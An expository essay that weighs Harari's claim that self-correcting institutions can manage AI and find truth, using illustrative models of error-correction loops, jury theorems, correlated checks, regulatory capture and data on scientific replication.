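# Whether human institutions can be relied on to manage AI and to find the truth

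## The claim that institutions correct themselves, and the objection to it

An institution is a set of roles and rules, such as a court, a scientific journal or a regulator, that outlasts the people who fill it. A common argument is that institutions can manage the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) because good ones find and correct their own mistakes. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes this argument at length in *Nexus* (2024), a history of how people have stored and shared information from the Stone Age to AI. Critics reply that universities, newspapers and governments often hide their mistakes, and that nobody should expect them to do better with AI. The dispute concerns two separate tasks, controlling a powerful technology and telling true statements from false ones.

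### Harari's argument

In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview filmed for the online publisher Big Think, Harari argues that nobody can anticipate how AI will develop over the next few decades, so no legislature can write rules today against every danger it will bring. He calls instead for "living institutions" that employ the best people, have the best technology and react to threats as they appear. He thinks a good institution has a strong self-correcting mechanism, his term for whatever lets it identify and fix its own mistakes. He compares this to a child learning to walk, who falls, gets up and tries something else. With AI, an institution would have to catch the machine's mistakes as well as its own.

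Yuval Noah Harari puts little trust in gifted individuals. In the prologue to *Nexus* he retells Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it, and he objects that the fable blames one person's character. He writes that human power always comes from large numbers of people cooperating. If that is right, the remedy has to lie in how the whole network handles information, because wiser leaders would not be enough.

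In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, Harari makes a separate argument, that truth takes more work to produce than fiction. A historian of the Roman Empire spends ten years on Latin and Greek and must still work out whether an inscription by Augustus is propaganda, while a novelist can write down the first thing that comes to mind. Truth is also complicated and often painful, whereas fiction can be as simple and flattering as readers like. Fiction therefore prevails in an open flood of information unless a society pays universities, newspapers and courts to do the expensive work of finding the truth. Harari's argument also requires these institutions to correct their mistakes, because a rich university can spend heavily and still be wrong.

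One of his examples is elections, which let voters decide that they chose the wrong party and try another. Scientific journals, he says, publish only corrections to earlier work, such as Einstein's corrections to Newton's physics. The US Constitution once permitted slavery, and Americans used its amendment procedure to forbid it. The Ten Commandments also take slavery for granted, but no procedure exists for changing their text.

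Gregory Hallam, an Orthodox priest who commented on the interview at Big Think, objected that Jews and Christians change their teaching by reinterpreting scripture while keeping its words. Harari grants that believers reinterpret, but counts only a change to the text as correction. He applies a looser standard to journals, counting every new finding as a correction, so a journal that printed new results each month and never withdrew a false one would still count as self-correcting. Australian Book Review gives a more demanding version of his view, in which science corrects itself through peer review (specialists checking a paper before it appears) and replication (testing a published finding again with independent evidence).

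It is also unclear what the "self" in self-correction refers to. By Harari's definition, an entity with such a mechanism does not have to rely on its environment to correct it. Yet voters are not members of the cabinet they dismiss, and a physicist who refutes a colleague often works at another university. Barcelona City Council's *Nexus*, a summary of the book, describes the legislature, executive, courts, press and academia as keeping one another in check. On that description, institutions correct each other, and only the country as a whole corrects itself. This makes Harari's position easier to defend, because a country could catch an AI company's errors even if the company were unwilling to look for them, provided that outsiders could see the errors and had some power over the company.

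The same thinking also appears in technical work on AI. *Alignment as Institutional Design (2026)*, a paper on making AI systems serve human interests, proposes boundaries, rules and feedback loops around the systems and describes the expected result as "imperfect but correctable".

### The objection

One reader of the Big Think interview thought Harari relied too heavily on human institutions, both to manage AI and to find the truth. The reader wrote that 2025 had shown that media, academia and political institutions have "no automatic desire" to correct themselves, and that people disregard facts when they want to gain or entrench power. In Philosophics' *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4*, a blog post on Harari's chapter about error, the writer agrees that self-correction is better than no self-correction but thinks Harari overrates how fast and how well it works, and largely overlooks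 money, power and self-interest.

Europinion's *Reflections on Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus* points out that Harari reports $183 million of lobbying by technology firms in 2022, and that he traces Facebook's promotion of hatred against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar to a business model built on holding users' attention. The review objects that he draws no conclusion from this evidence about the institutions he is counting on.

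None of these critics counts cases, so the objection has to stand on its reasoning. Set out in full, it goes something like this:

1. Managing AI and finding the truth both require institutions that correct their mistakes.
2. An institution has no wishes of its own. It corrects a mistake only if people who hold posts in it bring the mistake up and act on it.
3. Those people usually lose money, standing or power by admitting the mistake.
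4. People who stand to lose in this way will hide, deny or delay, unless someone can make hiding cost them more.
5. In the institutions that now deal with AI and with public knowledge, such pressure is often weak or missing.
6. Therefore nobody can rely on those institutions to manage AI or to find the truth.

The objection is weak where it assumes that everyone who could correct an error would lose by doing so. The scientist who made the error loses, but a rival may build a career on exposing it, and an opposition party gains from proving a minister's mistakes. The objection is strongest where no such rivals exist or where they also benefit from silence. How common those conditions are is an empirical question, and the answer may differ a good deal between a physics journal and an AI company.

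Critics also tend to conflate three claims of very different strength. The strongest is that institutions never correct themselves. The abolition of slavery by constitutional amendment is enough to refute it. The reader's remark about desire does not require a claim this strong, since people do many things, such as paying taxes, without an automatic desire to do them.

A more careful critic would say that institutions correct their mistakes only when somebody forces them to. This fits Harari's own examples rather well, since a government that loses an election leaves because it must. It also fits a case that Tom Johnson, a technical writer, uses against Harari. Johnson argues that Harari overlooks how far software makers already correct their products through feedback from users. Johnson (2025), in *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"*, recalls that users complained when OpenAI's GPT-5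 lost the warmth of earlier versions, and that the company restored it in version 5.1. He calls this self-correction driven by users. But those users noticed the fault at once and had good reason to complain. Users don't complain in this way about a fault they enjoy, or one that harms somebody else. If correction depends on pressure, it also depends on who can apply it, and Brian Martin (2026), in *AI futures*, remarks that neither AI nor the companies and governments developing it are under popular control.

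The last claim is that institutions do correct themselves, but too slowly for AI. The Philosophics post notes that some of Harari's own examples from science took decades. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that he told a public event in London in October 2026 that nobody has any idea how much time is left to act. He said humans are still in control, but wrong decisions could end that "within a very short time". In the Noema interview he also dismissed the idea that people could switch AI off after a couple of years if things went wrong, because by then it would be running inside hospitals, schools and armies everywhere. That belief is awkward for him, because trial and error works when mistakes do little harm, as when a child falls while learning to walk, but is a poor method when one error can be irreversible.

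### What Harari can reply

Harari says that *good* institutions can correct themselves, not that all existing ones do, and he sees a need for new ones. The epilogue of *Nexus*, in a passage quoted in California Review of Books' *Nexus*, calls for "the hard and rather mundane work" of building them. He also says that institutions can keep their outward form after losing their substance. He told Noema that dictators keep elections as a facade, and that a government can easily manipulate the vote once it controls the courts and the media. A dishonest newspaper or a timid university is therefore the kind of thing he warns about rather than a counterexample to his view.

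This disposes of the claim that institutions never correct themselves. It does less well against the claim that they need forcing, for two reasons.

The reply risks becoming true by definition. If a good institution is defined as one that corrects its mistakes, then good institutions will correct their mistakes with AI, but this doesn't help anyone identify them. To be useful, the theory has to name features that an observer can check before a failure happens, such as whether junior employees can report a fault without losing their jobs, or whether outsiders can compel the institution to answer questions.

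Who builds the institutions also matters, because new regulators come from parliaments that AI companies lobby, and new internal safeguards come from executives whom the safeguards would constrain. If those people have no reason to let anyone correct them, they have no reason to set up a body that would. Harari answers this sort of pessimism by arguing that interests do not determine everything people believe. In a passage that the Europinion reviewer quotes, he argues that if privileged people could believe only what protects their privileges, nothing except violence would ever move them. He cites the growing scale of human cooperation and falling military budgets as evidence that people are not so limited. The reviewer answers that the strong can dominate without fighting, and that Harari says so himself when he warns of "data colonies", countries that foreign firms or governments control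 through information.

Neither side wins this argument outright. Flawed people have built institutions that can correct themselves. The US Constitution, for example, protected slavery but also included an amendment procedure. That shows this is possible, but not that it is likely or quick, and the California Review of Books calls Harari's hope a long shot. His reply mostly shifts the objection from whether institutions correct themselves to whether the people able to build better ones have any reason to do so.

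He could answer the objection about speed differently, by arguing that living institutions with good staff and good technology should react faster than a legislature revising a statute. According to The Nerve, he also told the London audience that he does not want AI development stopped, but that nobody should race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This is sensible, but it is a concession, because if institutions can keep up only when developers hold back, then self-correction is not enough by itself and someone has to control the pace.

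### Peirce, Merton, Rauch and Laudan

In the late nineteenth century, long before the worry about AI, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that any kind of inquiry can correct itself if people carry it through. He thought the inquirer needed only "a hearty and active desire to learn what is true". Harari's reader at Big Think found almost exactly that desire missing.

In a 1942 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described "organised scepticism" as one of the norms of science: scientists suspend judgement and examine every claim by common standards, whoever makes it. He attributed the rarity of fraud to checking by expert rivals, not to scientists being more honest than other people. On Merton's account, the scientific community can find a mistake even when the scientist who made it badly wants to be right, or wants to hide it.

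Jonathan Rauch, an American journalist, extended this beyond science in *The Constitution of Knowledge* (2021). His network includes journalists, courts and government agencies as well as researchers. Its two rules are that nobody gets the final say and that no statement counts as true because of who made it. People are bad at seeing their own biases and good at seeing other people's, so Rauch wants a system in which they check one another. Johnson finds "essentially the same thing" in Rauch and Harari, though Rauch explains more explicitly why the checker should be somebody else. Rauch's scheme depends on the checkers being really different from one another. If they share a source, a method or an interest, they will make the same mistakes, known as correlated errors, and their agreement will be weak evidence that they are right.

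In a 1973 essay on Peirce, the philosopher Larry Laudan separated two claims about self-correction that earlier writers had often made together. The first is that a method will eventually reveal that a theory is false. The second, larger claim is that the method also brings us nearer the truth by supplying something better to replace the theory. Laudan argued that Peirce had made the larger claim plausible only for a narrow kind of problem, estimating a proportion from samples.

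That kind of problem illustrates real self-correction. Suppose a fraction *p* of an AI system's answers are wrong. An inspector draws *n* answers at random, finds *m* wrong ones, and estimates *p* as *m/n*. The typical error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which shrinks as *n* grows. If 4% of answers are wrong, a sample of 100 typically misses the true figure by about 2 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about 0.2. Repeating the procedure tends to bring the estimate closer to the truth, so the inspector needs patience but no special insight.

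Suppose the staff who check the answers report only one in four of the faults they find. The estimate then settles at 1% instead of 4%, and a larger sample only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Even with the correct figure, someone would still have to work out what causes the faults and think of a better design to remove them, because sampling only estimates how common the faults are.

Elections have the same limitation. When voters throw out a government, they show that they are dissatisfied with it, but they do not learn which policy would have worked, and the next government may do worse. In the Big Think interview, Harari himself describes elections as "let's try something else", which means a change but not necessarily an improvement.

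### The correction loop

"Self-correction" is therefore too broad a term to test. It helps to divide it into the five steps from an error to its remedy, called the correction loop: noticing, reporting, admitting, repairing and spreading.

Suppose a hospital's software misreads a certain kind of scan. A radiologist has to *notice* that some results are wrong and *report* the problem to someone who can act on it. The hospital and the manufacturer have to *admit* that the software is at fault, not the radiologist or the patient. The manufacturer then has to *repair* it with a version that works better. Finally, the repair has to *spread* to everyone who relied on the error, so that every other hospital with the software installs the new version and patients with false results get a second reading.

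A failure at any step leaves at least part of the harm in place, and different failures call for different remedies. Money and power interfere most with reporting and admitting errors, where a particular person has something to lose. Laudan's gap occurs at the repair step. Delay can build up at any step, and the total delay matters when an error is irreversible. Spreading the correction depends partly on trust, and Robinson reports in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review for the magazine Philosophy Now, that polls show trust declining. A patient who no longer believes the hospital may ignore its letter about the second reading, even when the letter is correct.

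## What has to go right for an error to be corrected

Simple arithmetic shows how the five steps of the correction loop combine. The chances, delays and sums of money in it are illustrative, not measured, and matter only for the patterns they produce. Figures from real institutions appear with their source.

### Five steps in a row

Suppose there are 100 faults like the one that makes the hospital software misread a certain kind of scan, and staff *notice* 80 of them. They can miss the other 20 even if nobody hides anything, because the manufacturer keeps no record of how often radiologists overrule the software, or because the hospital defines an error too narrowly. Patients are unlikely to notice these faults either, since someone the software wrongly clears of a tumour may feel fine for months.

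Staff *report* seven in ten of the faults they notice, which leaves 56. A head of department who treats bad news as disloyalty can block a report, or the radiologist may not bother to make one. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) cites research by Ethan Burris of the University of Texas at Austin, who found that employees stay silent either because they fear punishment or because they have learned that speaking up changes nothing. A rule against punishing whistleblowers helps only the employees who fear punishment.

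The hospital and the manufacturer *admit* six in ten of the reported faults, about 34. Lawyers worried about liability can stop an admission. So can a regulator that approved the software and would have to own up to a mistake of its own. The manufacturer *repairs* seven in ten of the admitted faults, about 24, unless its engineers cannot find the cause or its managers refuse to pay for the work. Finally, the repair *spreads* to everyone who relied on the software in eight cases out of ten. A hospital that never installs the update, or has lost track of its former patients, can block this step with no ill will at all. The chance of getting through the whole loop is:

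0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.19

So the loop completes about 19 times in 100, even though each step succeeds more often than it fails. The figures can be multiplied because each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. An improvement of a fixed size helps most at the weakest step, but even there the gain is small. Raising the chance of admission from 0.6 to 0.7 lifts the total from 19 to 22 in 100. If all five steps worked nine times in ten, the loop would still complete only 59 times in 100.

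The model is strict, because it counts a repair that reaches only half the hospitals as a failure and allows only one attempt. If a fault got three independent attempts at the whole loop, at least one would succeed about 46% of the time. Persistence therefore helps a good deal, provided that the attempts are independent. They may not be, since a hospital whose lawyers blocked the first admission of a fault will probably block the next one too.

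*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a July 2025 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), comes close to measuring the whole process of correction, from recording harm to making changes in response. Reviewers had already identified cases of harm among patients on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and the inspector general's staff asked the hospitals how they had handled those cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered about 266 cases. Their reporting systems had no record of 49% of these, and for another 16% it was unclear whether a record existed. Lean Blog adds that, of the 48 recorded cases with further information, hospitals investigated 17 and made changes after 11.

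If those 48 were typical, somewhere between 8 and 12 of every 100 harms led to any improvement. Some of the harms were side effects of proper treatment, so this figure doesn't exactly measure how often errors are corrected. But much of the loss came at the very start, when hospitals missed the harm. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as harm. Hospitals now miss a smaller share of harms than in 2012, when they missed 86%.

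Other institutions fail at the reporting step. A fall that puts a resident in hospital with a major injury is hard to overlook, yet a September 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of such falls among their Medicare residents.

### Many judges

An obvious way to improve the odds is to ask more people whether something is wrong. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his result in modern form. An odd number *n* of judges vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Condorcet's jury theorem makes two assumptions:

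- Competence: each judge is right with the same probability *p*, and *p* is greater than ½.
- Independence: whether one judge is right has no bearing on the chance that another is.

The probability that the majority is right then rises as *n* grows, and approaches 1. This probability is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*. Each vote is like a toss of a coin weighted towards the truth, and the more tosses there are, the less likely it is that most land on the wrong side.

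If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right about 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, so a large committee whose members are wrong more often than right is far less reliable than any one of them.

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Suppose that half the time all 101 judges copy one colleague. When they do, the committee's accuracy is only that colleague's 60% instead of 98%, so its overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60%, or about 79%.

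Less obvious copying can do more damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model with an "opinion leader" whom each of the other voters copies with some probability. If that probability is one half and each voter decides independently whether to copy, then when the leader is wrong, about 50 of the other 100 judges copy the mistake and 20 of the remaining 50 make it on their own. The wrong answer wins by roughly 70 votes to 30. The majority sides with the leader almost every time, whether the leader is right or wrong, so the 101 judges are right about 60% of the time, no more often than a single judge. A large group can reliably overrule a mistaken leader only if each member copies less than one time in six.

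Secret ballots stop judges from copying each other but do not make them independent, because judges who never meet may have read the same misleading document. Suppose the shared evidence is sound in 80% of cases, where each judge is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, where each judge is right only 20% of the time. On average, each judge is still right 60% of the time, as before, but the majority is right in about 80% of cases instead of 98%. Adding a thousand more judges would not raise that figure, because most of them would also be wrong when the evidence was misleading.

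Discussion lets people pool what they know, which is usually good, but it also leaves them relying on the same sources. A sensible compromise is to collect opinions before the discussion starts. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recommends this for AI systems that review scientific papers, because systems that look separate may share a model and its mistakes.

### Several checks in a row

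Many institutions use layers of checks in place of a vote. For example, a manufacturer tests medical software, a regulator examines it and a hospital tries it out, and any one of them can report an error. If each check misses 20% of errors and the misses are independent, all three miss 0.8% of errors (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

Now suppose that 10% of errors are invisible to all three, perhaps because they all use the same set of test scans and it contains no children. Each check still misses 20% of errors overall, so anyone who audited them one at a time would see no difference. Each must therefore miss one in nine of the errors that it is able to see, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. Together they miss:

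0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

That is about 10%, more than twelve times the 0.8% that the hospital might think it had.

Adding a fourth check of the same kind barely helps, and about 10% of errors still get through. A fourth check that misses half of all errors would cut that to about 5%, provided its misses are unrelated to those of the other checks. A mediocre reviewer from outside the group can therefore be more useful than another excellent one from inside it. This is awkward for institutions that choose reviewers by their credentials, because people with the same credentials have often learned the same methods.

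### Delay

A correction may come too late to do much good. If the harm from an error doubles every *d* months and the correction takes effect after *T* months, the harm will have grown by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) by then.

Suppose an institution takes 24 months to correct an error. If the harm doubles every 24 months, it is twice as large when the correction arrives. If it doubles every 4 months, it doubles six times and is 64 times as large. The delay is the same in both cases, so a record of adequate corrections in a slow-moving field is weak evidence of how the same institution would cope in a fast-moving one.

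The delay *T* is the sum of the time spent on all five steps, so a month lost at any step has the same effect on the final harm. If the harm doubles every 4 months, saving 4 months on legal review or on installing the update halves the final harm. If it doubles every 24 months, the same saving reduces the final harm by only about 11%.

The formula assumes that a correction works whenever it arrives, which is false for errors that become irreversible. A court can release and compensate a prisoner it clears after two years, but not one it clears after his execution. For such errors, whether the correction comes in time matters more than the size of the harm at month 24. If an error has a 3% chance of becoming irreversible each month, the chance that people can still correct it is 0.97¹² ≈ 69% after a year and 0.97²⁴ ≈ 48% after two.

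Some errors also remove the people who would have corrected them, as when voters elect a government that then takes over the courts. Persistence doesn't help in such cases, because there is no second attempt. If advanced AI allows only one try, as some people argue, institutions have to find the important mistakes beforehand, through tests and near misses.

### Who has a reason to act

So far the chances have been fixed numbers, but they depend on what people gain or lose by acting. Mancur Olson (2008), in *Collective action*, summarises a theory he first published in 1965. When many people share an interest, each of them benefits from a campaign whether or not they help, and one person's help hardly affects the result. A self-interested member of a large group therefore does nothing. Someone who acts for a group of identical members receives a tenth of the benefit if the group has ten members,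 and a millionth if it has a million.

Suppose five manufacturers save $100 million a year between them by leaving a fault in their software, and the fault costs 50 million patients $4 a year each. Correcting it would save patients $200 million a year, twice what it would cost the manufacturers. But each manufacturer has $20 million a year at stake and can sensibly spend several million on lawyers and lobbyists. No patient will spend an afternoon on the matter for $4, and most will never find out that they are paying. The manufacturers will usually be better organised than the patients because each has much more to lose, even though the patients lose more in total.

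Olson allows that large groups do organise when they can offer something that only contributors receive, which he calls a selective incentive. Associations of doctors and lawyers, for example, give their members journals, referrals and insurance. The unemployed have nothing similar to offer each other, and most taxpayers and consumers do not belong to an organisation that works mainly for them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* adds that a small part of a large group may gain enough to pay for the whole effort. In the example, an insurer that bears the costs of 5 million patients loses $20 million a year, as much as a manufacturer saves, so it has a strong reason to investigate. Self-interest only partly explains why people contribute. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom writes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", but according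 to Törnberg, her own research showed communities sustaining cooperation through rules on membership, monitoring and penalties.

Olson's theory also helps explain why rivals are such useful critics. A scientist who refutes a competitor gets the credit alone, though everyone who learns the truth benefits. Without such a reward, correction depends on people who will make sacrifices for others. Such people exist, but an institution would be unwise to rely on finding one for every error.

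### Capture, and the case against it

The state pays regulators to act for the scattered majority, but the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Parties need votes and money, and an industry with a lot at stake can supply both. Voters have little reason to study a policy that costs each of them a small sum. Stigler's example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. He thought voters would have rejected it in a direct and informed vote. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

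Stigler's account applies to noticing an error as well as admitting one. He wrote that if a policy harms each person only slightly, discovering the harm isn't worth their effort. An industry that benefits from the policy then has no need to silence anyone.

Economists now call this capture, meaning that a regulator serves the industry it is meant to check. The theory has met serious objections, starting with one to the phrase "as a rule". In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, calls Stigler's claim false. He lists rules that the affected industries fought and failed to stop, among them a 2014 requirement for rear-view cameras in new cars, which officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. In the same collection, the economist Sam Peltzman agrees that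 industries often resist new regulation, but thinks they then gain a large say in how the new agency behaves. If Peltzman is right, knowing that AI companies opposed the creation of an AI regulator would not help us much to predict how it will act ten years later.

Captured policies also sometimes collapse. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that within a few years of Stigler's article the United States began to deregulate airlines, trucking and other industries whose firms the old rules had protected from competition. In 1971 Peltzman sat on a White House committee that wanted more competition in freight transport. Its plan died after Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that truckers and their union had frightened too many congressmen. Ford revived the plan as president in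 1975, and by 1980 Congress had enacted all of it. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation and the mounting bill for bankrupt railways, which had made the old system too expensive to keep. Economists had understood the fault for years, but Congress corrected it only after the expense of keeping the system had risen.

Stigler's own evidence was thin, as he partly admitted. He found that American states set looser weight limits for trucks where railway journeys were longer, and inferred that railways had pushed for tight limits wherever trucks competed with them. Carrigan and Coglianese report that legislatures concerned with public safety could have produced the same pattern, because long railway journeys are typical of thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people.

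Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, respond to this weakness with a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in terms an opponent could dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and did enough to cause it. The test guards against treating every decision that pleases a company as corrupt. But The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* observes that probably no case passes it without controversy, not even the Civil Aeronautics Board. Because almost no case meets the standard, a lack of proven cases does not show that capture is rare.

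Carpenter and Moss are more persuasive when they argue that capture comes in degrees. Under what they call weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In the model of the loop, such influence might lower the chance of admitting an error from 0.6 to 0.3. The loop would then complete 9 times in 100 instead of 19, which is bad but still worth having. A strict reading of Stigler's theory would put the figure near zero, but the record of rules passed against industry opposition does not support that.

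Sunstein also suggests a form of capture that needs no pressure or bribery, which he calls "epistemic capture". He argues that regulators usually believe in the rules they make, but if most of their information comes from one side, they may sincerely believe only part of the truth. The problem is the same as with layered checks, because a regulator that relies on a company's own test results shares the company's blind spots, however honest its staff are.

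### A checklist of conditions

Harari's theory needed signs of a good institution that an observer can look for before a failure. The following questions supply some.

1. **Independence.** Do the checkers get their evidence, methods and income from somewhere other than the people they check? Do they form a view before they hear one another's?
2. **Reward for reporting.** What happened to the last few people who reported a fault? Did anyone tell them what came of it?
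3. **Power to act.** Can somebody who does not profit from the error order a halt, a recall or a disclosure? The inspector general who studied the hospitals could only recommend. One recommendation was that the agency that runs Medicare should have its inspectors give priority to the rule that holds hospitals accountable for harm, and HHS OIG closed that recommendation in November 2025 with the agency not having carried it out.
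4. **Speed.** How long did the last correction take, from the first complaint to the last person affected? How fast would the harm grow in that time?
5. **Reversibility.** If everyone turns out to be wrong, what will be left to repair, and will anyone still be able to repair it?

These conditions can work against each other. Outsiders who gather their own evidence are slower than insiders who already have it. Companies have more reason to capture a regulator that can stop a product than one that can only write reports. Generous rewards for reporting errors may bring in so many weak complaints that the serious ones wait longer.

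Whether an institution can undo a change depends less on its character than on how it introduces the change. A hospital can try the scanning software in one ward and keep the old method running beside it, but it has to choose to do this before anyone knows whether there is an error to correct.

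## How science corrects its errors, and how often

Harari and Merton both treat science as a model of self-correction. Its record is easier to measure than that of most institutions because papers, corrections and citations are public. In the standard account, reviewers catch most mistakes before a paper appears. If they miss one, other scientists repeat the study and get a different result, the journal corrects or retracts (formally withdraws) the paper, and researchers stop relying on it.

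In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues reported that people who had just exerted self-control had less of it left for the next task, an effect they called ego depletion. Their experiment had 67 participants, and the gap between its groups was about two standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested the idea on 2,141 people and found almost no difference. Baumeister disputes that replication, which used a modified, computer-based task, so ego depletion may still turn out to be real. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers cited the 1998 paper 191 times in 2015 and 199 times in 2019, and that only about a fifth of the articles citing it after the failed replication mentioned that replication.

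### What peer review lets through

Peer reviewers read a manuscript and judge whether its methods support its conclusions. They seldom rerun the analysis, and often they couldn't. SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, looked for the data behind 600 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and found them available for only 24%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). When SCORE's researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers, they reproduced the published result at least approximately for 74% and exactly for 54%.

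A paper can also reach a false conclusion when all its calculations are correct. Journals prefer results that are statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time. In a sample of 200 papers, SCORE's researchers estimated that about 90% of the reported results were significant. Most studies that find no significant effect go unpublished. Because of this preference, journals publish many false findings even if every researcher is honest.

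*Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (Ioannidis, 2012) presents a calculation from the psychologists Harold Pashler and Christine Harris. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. A typical study in the field has about a 35% chance of detecting a real effect, so 35 of the true hypotheses produce a significant result. Of the 900 false ones, 5%, or 45, produce one by chance. If journals publish all 80 significant results, 45 of them (56%) are false.

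### Ioannidis's six outcomes

John Ioannidis, a medical researcher at Stanford University, accepts that replication can correct errors like these but argues that nothing guarantees it will happen. A false finding stays in the literature until somebody tests it again, and in psychology hardly anybody does. He cites a search of the 100 most-cited psychology journals since 1900, in which about 1% of papers were replications. Only 18% of those replications repeated the original procedure instead of testing the same idea another way, and fewer than half came from an entirely different group of researchers.

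He sorts published discoveries by whether they are true and by what replication makes of them. The percentages are his rough estimates for psychology.

| | Replication reaches the right answer | Replication reaches the wrong answer | Nobody replicates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discovery is true** | Optimal: 1% at most | False non-replication: far below 1% | Unconfirmed genuine discovery: 43% |
| **Discovery is false** | Self-correcting: 1% at most | Perpetuated fallacy: 2% | Unchallenged fallacy: 53% |

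The process people mean when they call science self-correcting accounts for at most one discovery in a hundred. Perpetuated fallacies are about twice as common. They arise when researchers repeat their own work, or that of allies who believe the same theory, and carry the original bias into the new study. The errors in the two studies are then correlated, as in the jury arithmetic. Such a replication is worse than none, because it makes readers more confident in a false claim.

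The large numbers in the last column depend heavily on a guess that one psychological hypothesis in ten is true. If half were true, the same calculation would give 175 true discoveries and 25 false ones, and only an eighth of the literature would be wrong. Ioannidis partly allows for this, saying that unchallenged fallacies could make up anywhere from 30% to 95% of discoveries, depending on the subfield. His case that replication is rare rests on counting papers and is much firmer than his case that most findings are false.

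He attributes the rarity to poor rewards. Merton expected rivals to check each other's work, but a psychologist who spends a year refuting a colleague may end up with "only headaches instead of any credit", since editors and reviewers have tended to look down on replications. The rivalry Merton relied on works best where the original claim is famous and quick to check, as with some genetic studies, where a refutation can be an attractive thing to publish.

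Ioannidis thinks that pointing to working aeroplanes and computers is a weak defence of science. True findings can increase every year while false ones increase faster, and the successes do not help a reader decide which of the remaining papers to believe.

### How many findings replicate

Much better evidence came from SCORE in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replicators used the original materials where they could and had their plans reviewed in advance. A typical replication was large enough to have a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original.

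Counting each paper once, 49.3% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a significant result with the same pattern as the original. For 40%, the new study found no significant effect, and for almost 10% it found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other, so that share fell from about 6% to about 1%. An effect can therefore count as replicated and still be too small to matter in practice.

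Ioannidis's figures imply that about 44% of psychology's published discoveries are genuine, which is close to SCORE's success rate. The match is only suggestive, because SCORE also covered five other disciplines, including economics and education, and because a field that tested more true hypotheses but reported its results more selectively could have produced the same rate.

The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data and asking whether the combined evidence supports the claim. This is generous, because the pooled data include the original result, which journals had selected for being positive. The lowest comes from asking whether the original effect lies within the replication's margin of error. Even a real effect fails this test if the first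 study overstated or understated it by more than that margin. Half is a fair summary for somebody who only wants to know whether an effect exists. Somebody who needs to know its size, such as a government choosing between two school programmes, should expect a lower rate.

Tyner and colleagues warn against reading their results as a list of true and false claims. A replication can miss a real effect by chance, or because it differs from the original in a way nobody thought important. A successful replication can repeat a flaw in the original design. Since they chose only positive results, the effects were bound to be somewhat smaller on average in the replications, just as people picked for scoring well on one test will score lower on average on the next. They could not replicate expensive studies as easily as cheap ones, and they finished replications for 164 of the 198 papers they started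 on. Nobody knows the ideal success rate, because a field that takes risks on unlikely ideas should expect many of them to fail. They conclude that the real problem is overconfidence in published findings.

Replicators make mistakes too. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* describes several cases from an earlier psychology project in which the replication's own data were flawed. The original authors found the problem every time, as one would expect, since they had the most to gain. Their replies are posted online beside the replication reports, but the project never changed the status of those studies from "failed" to "invalid".

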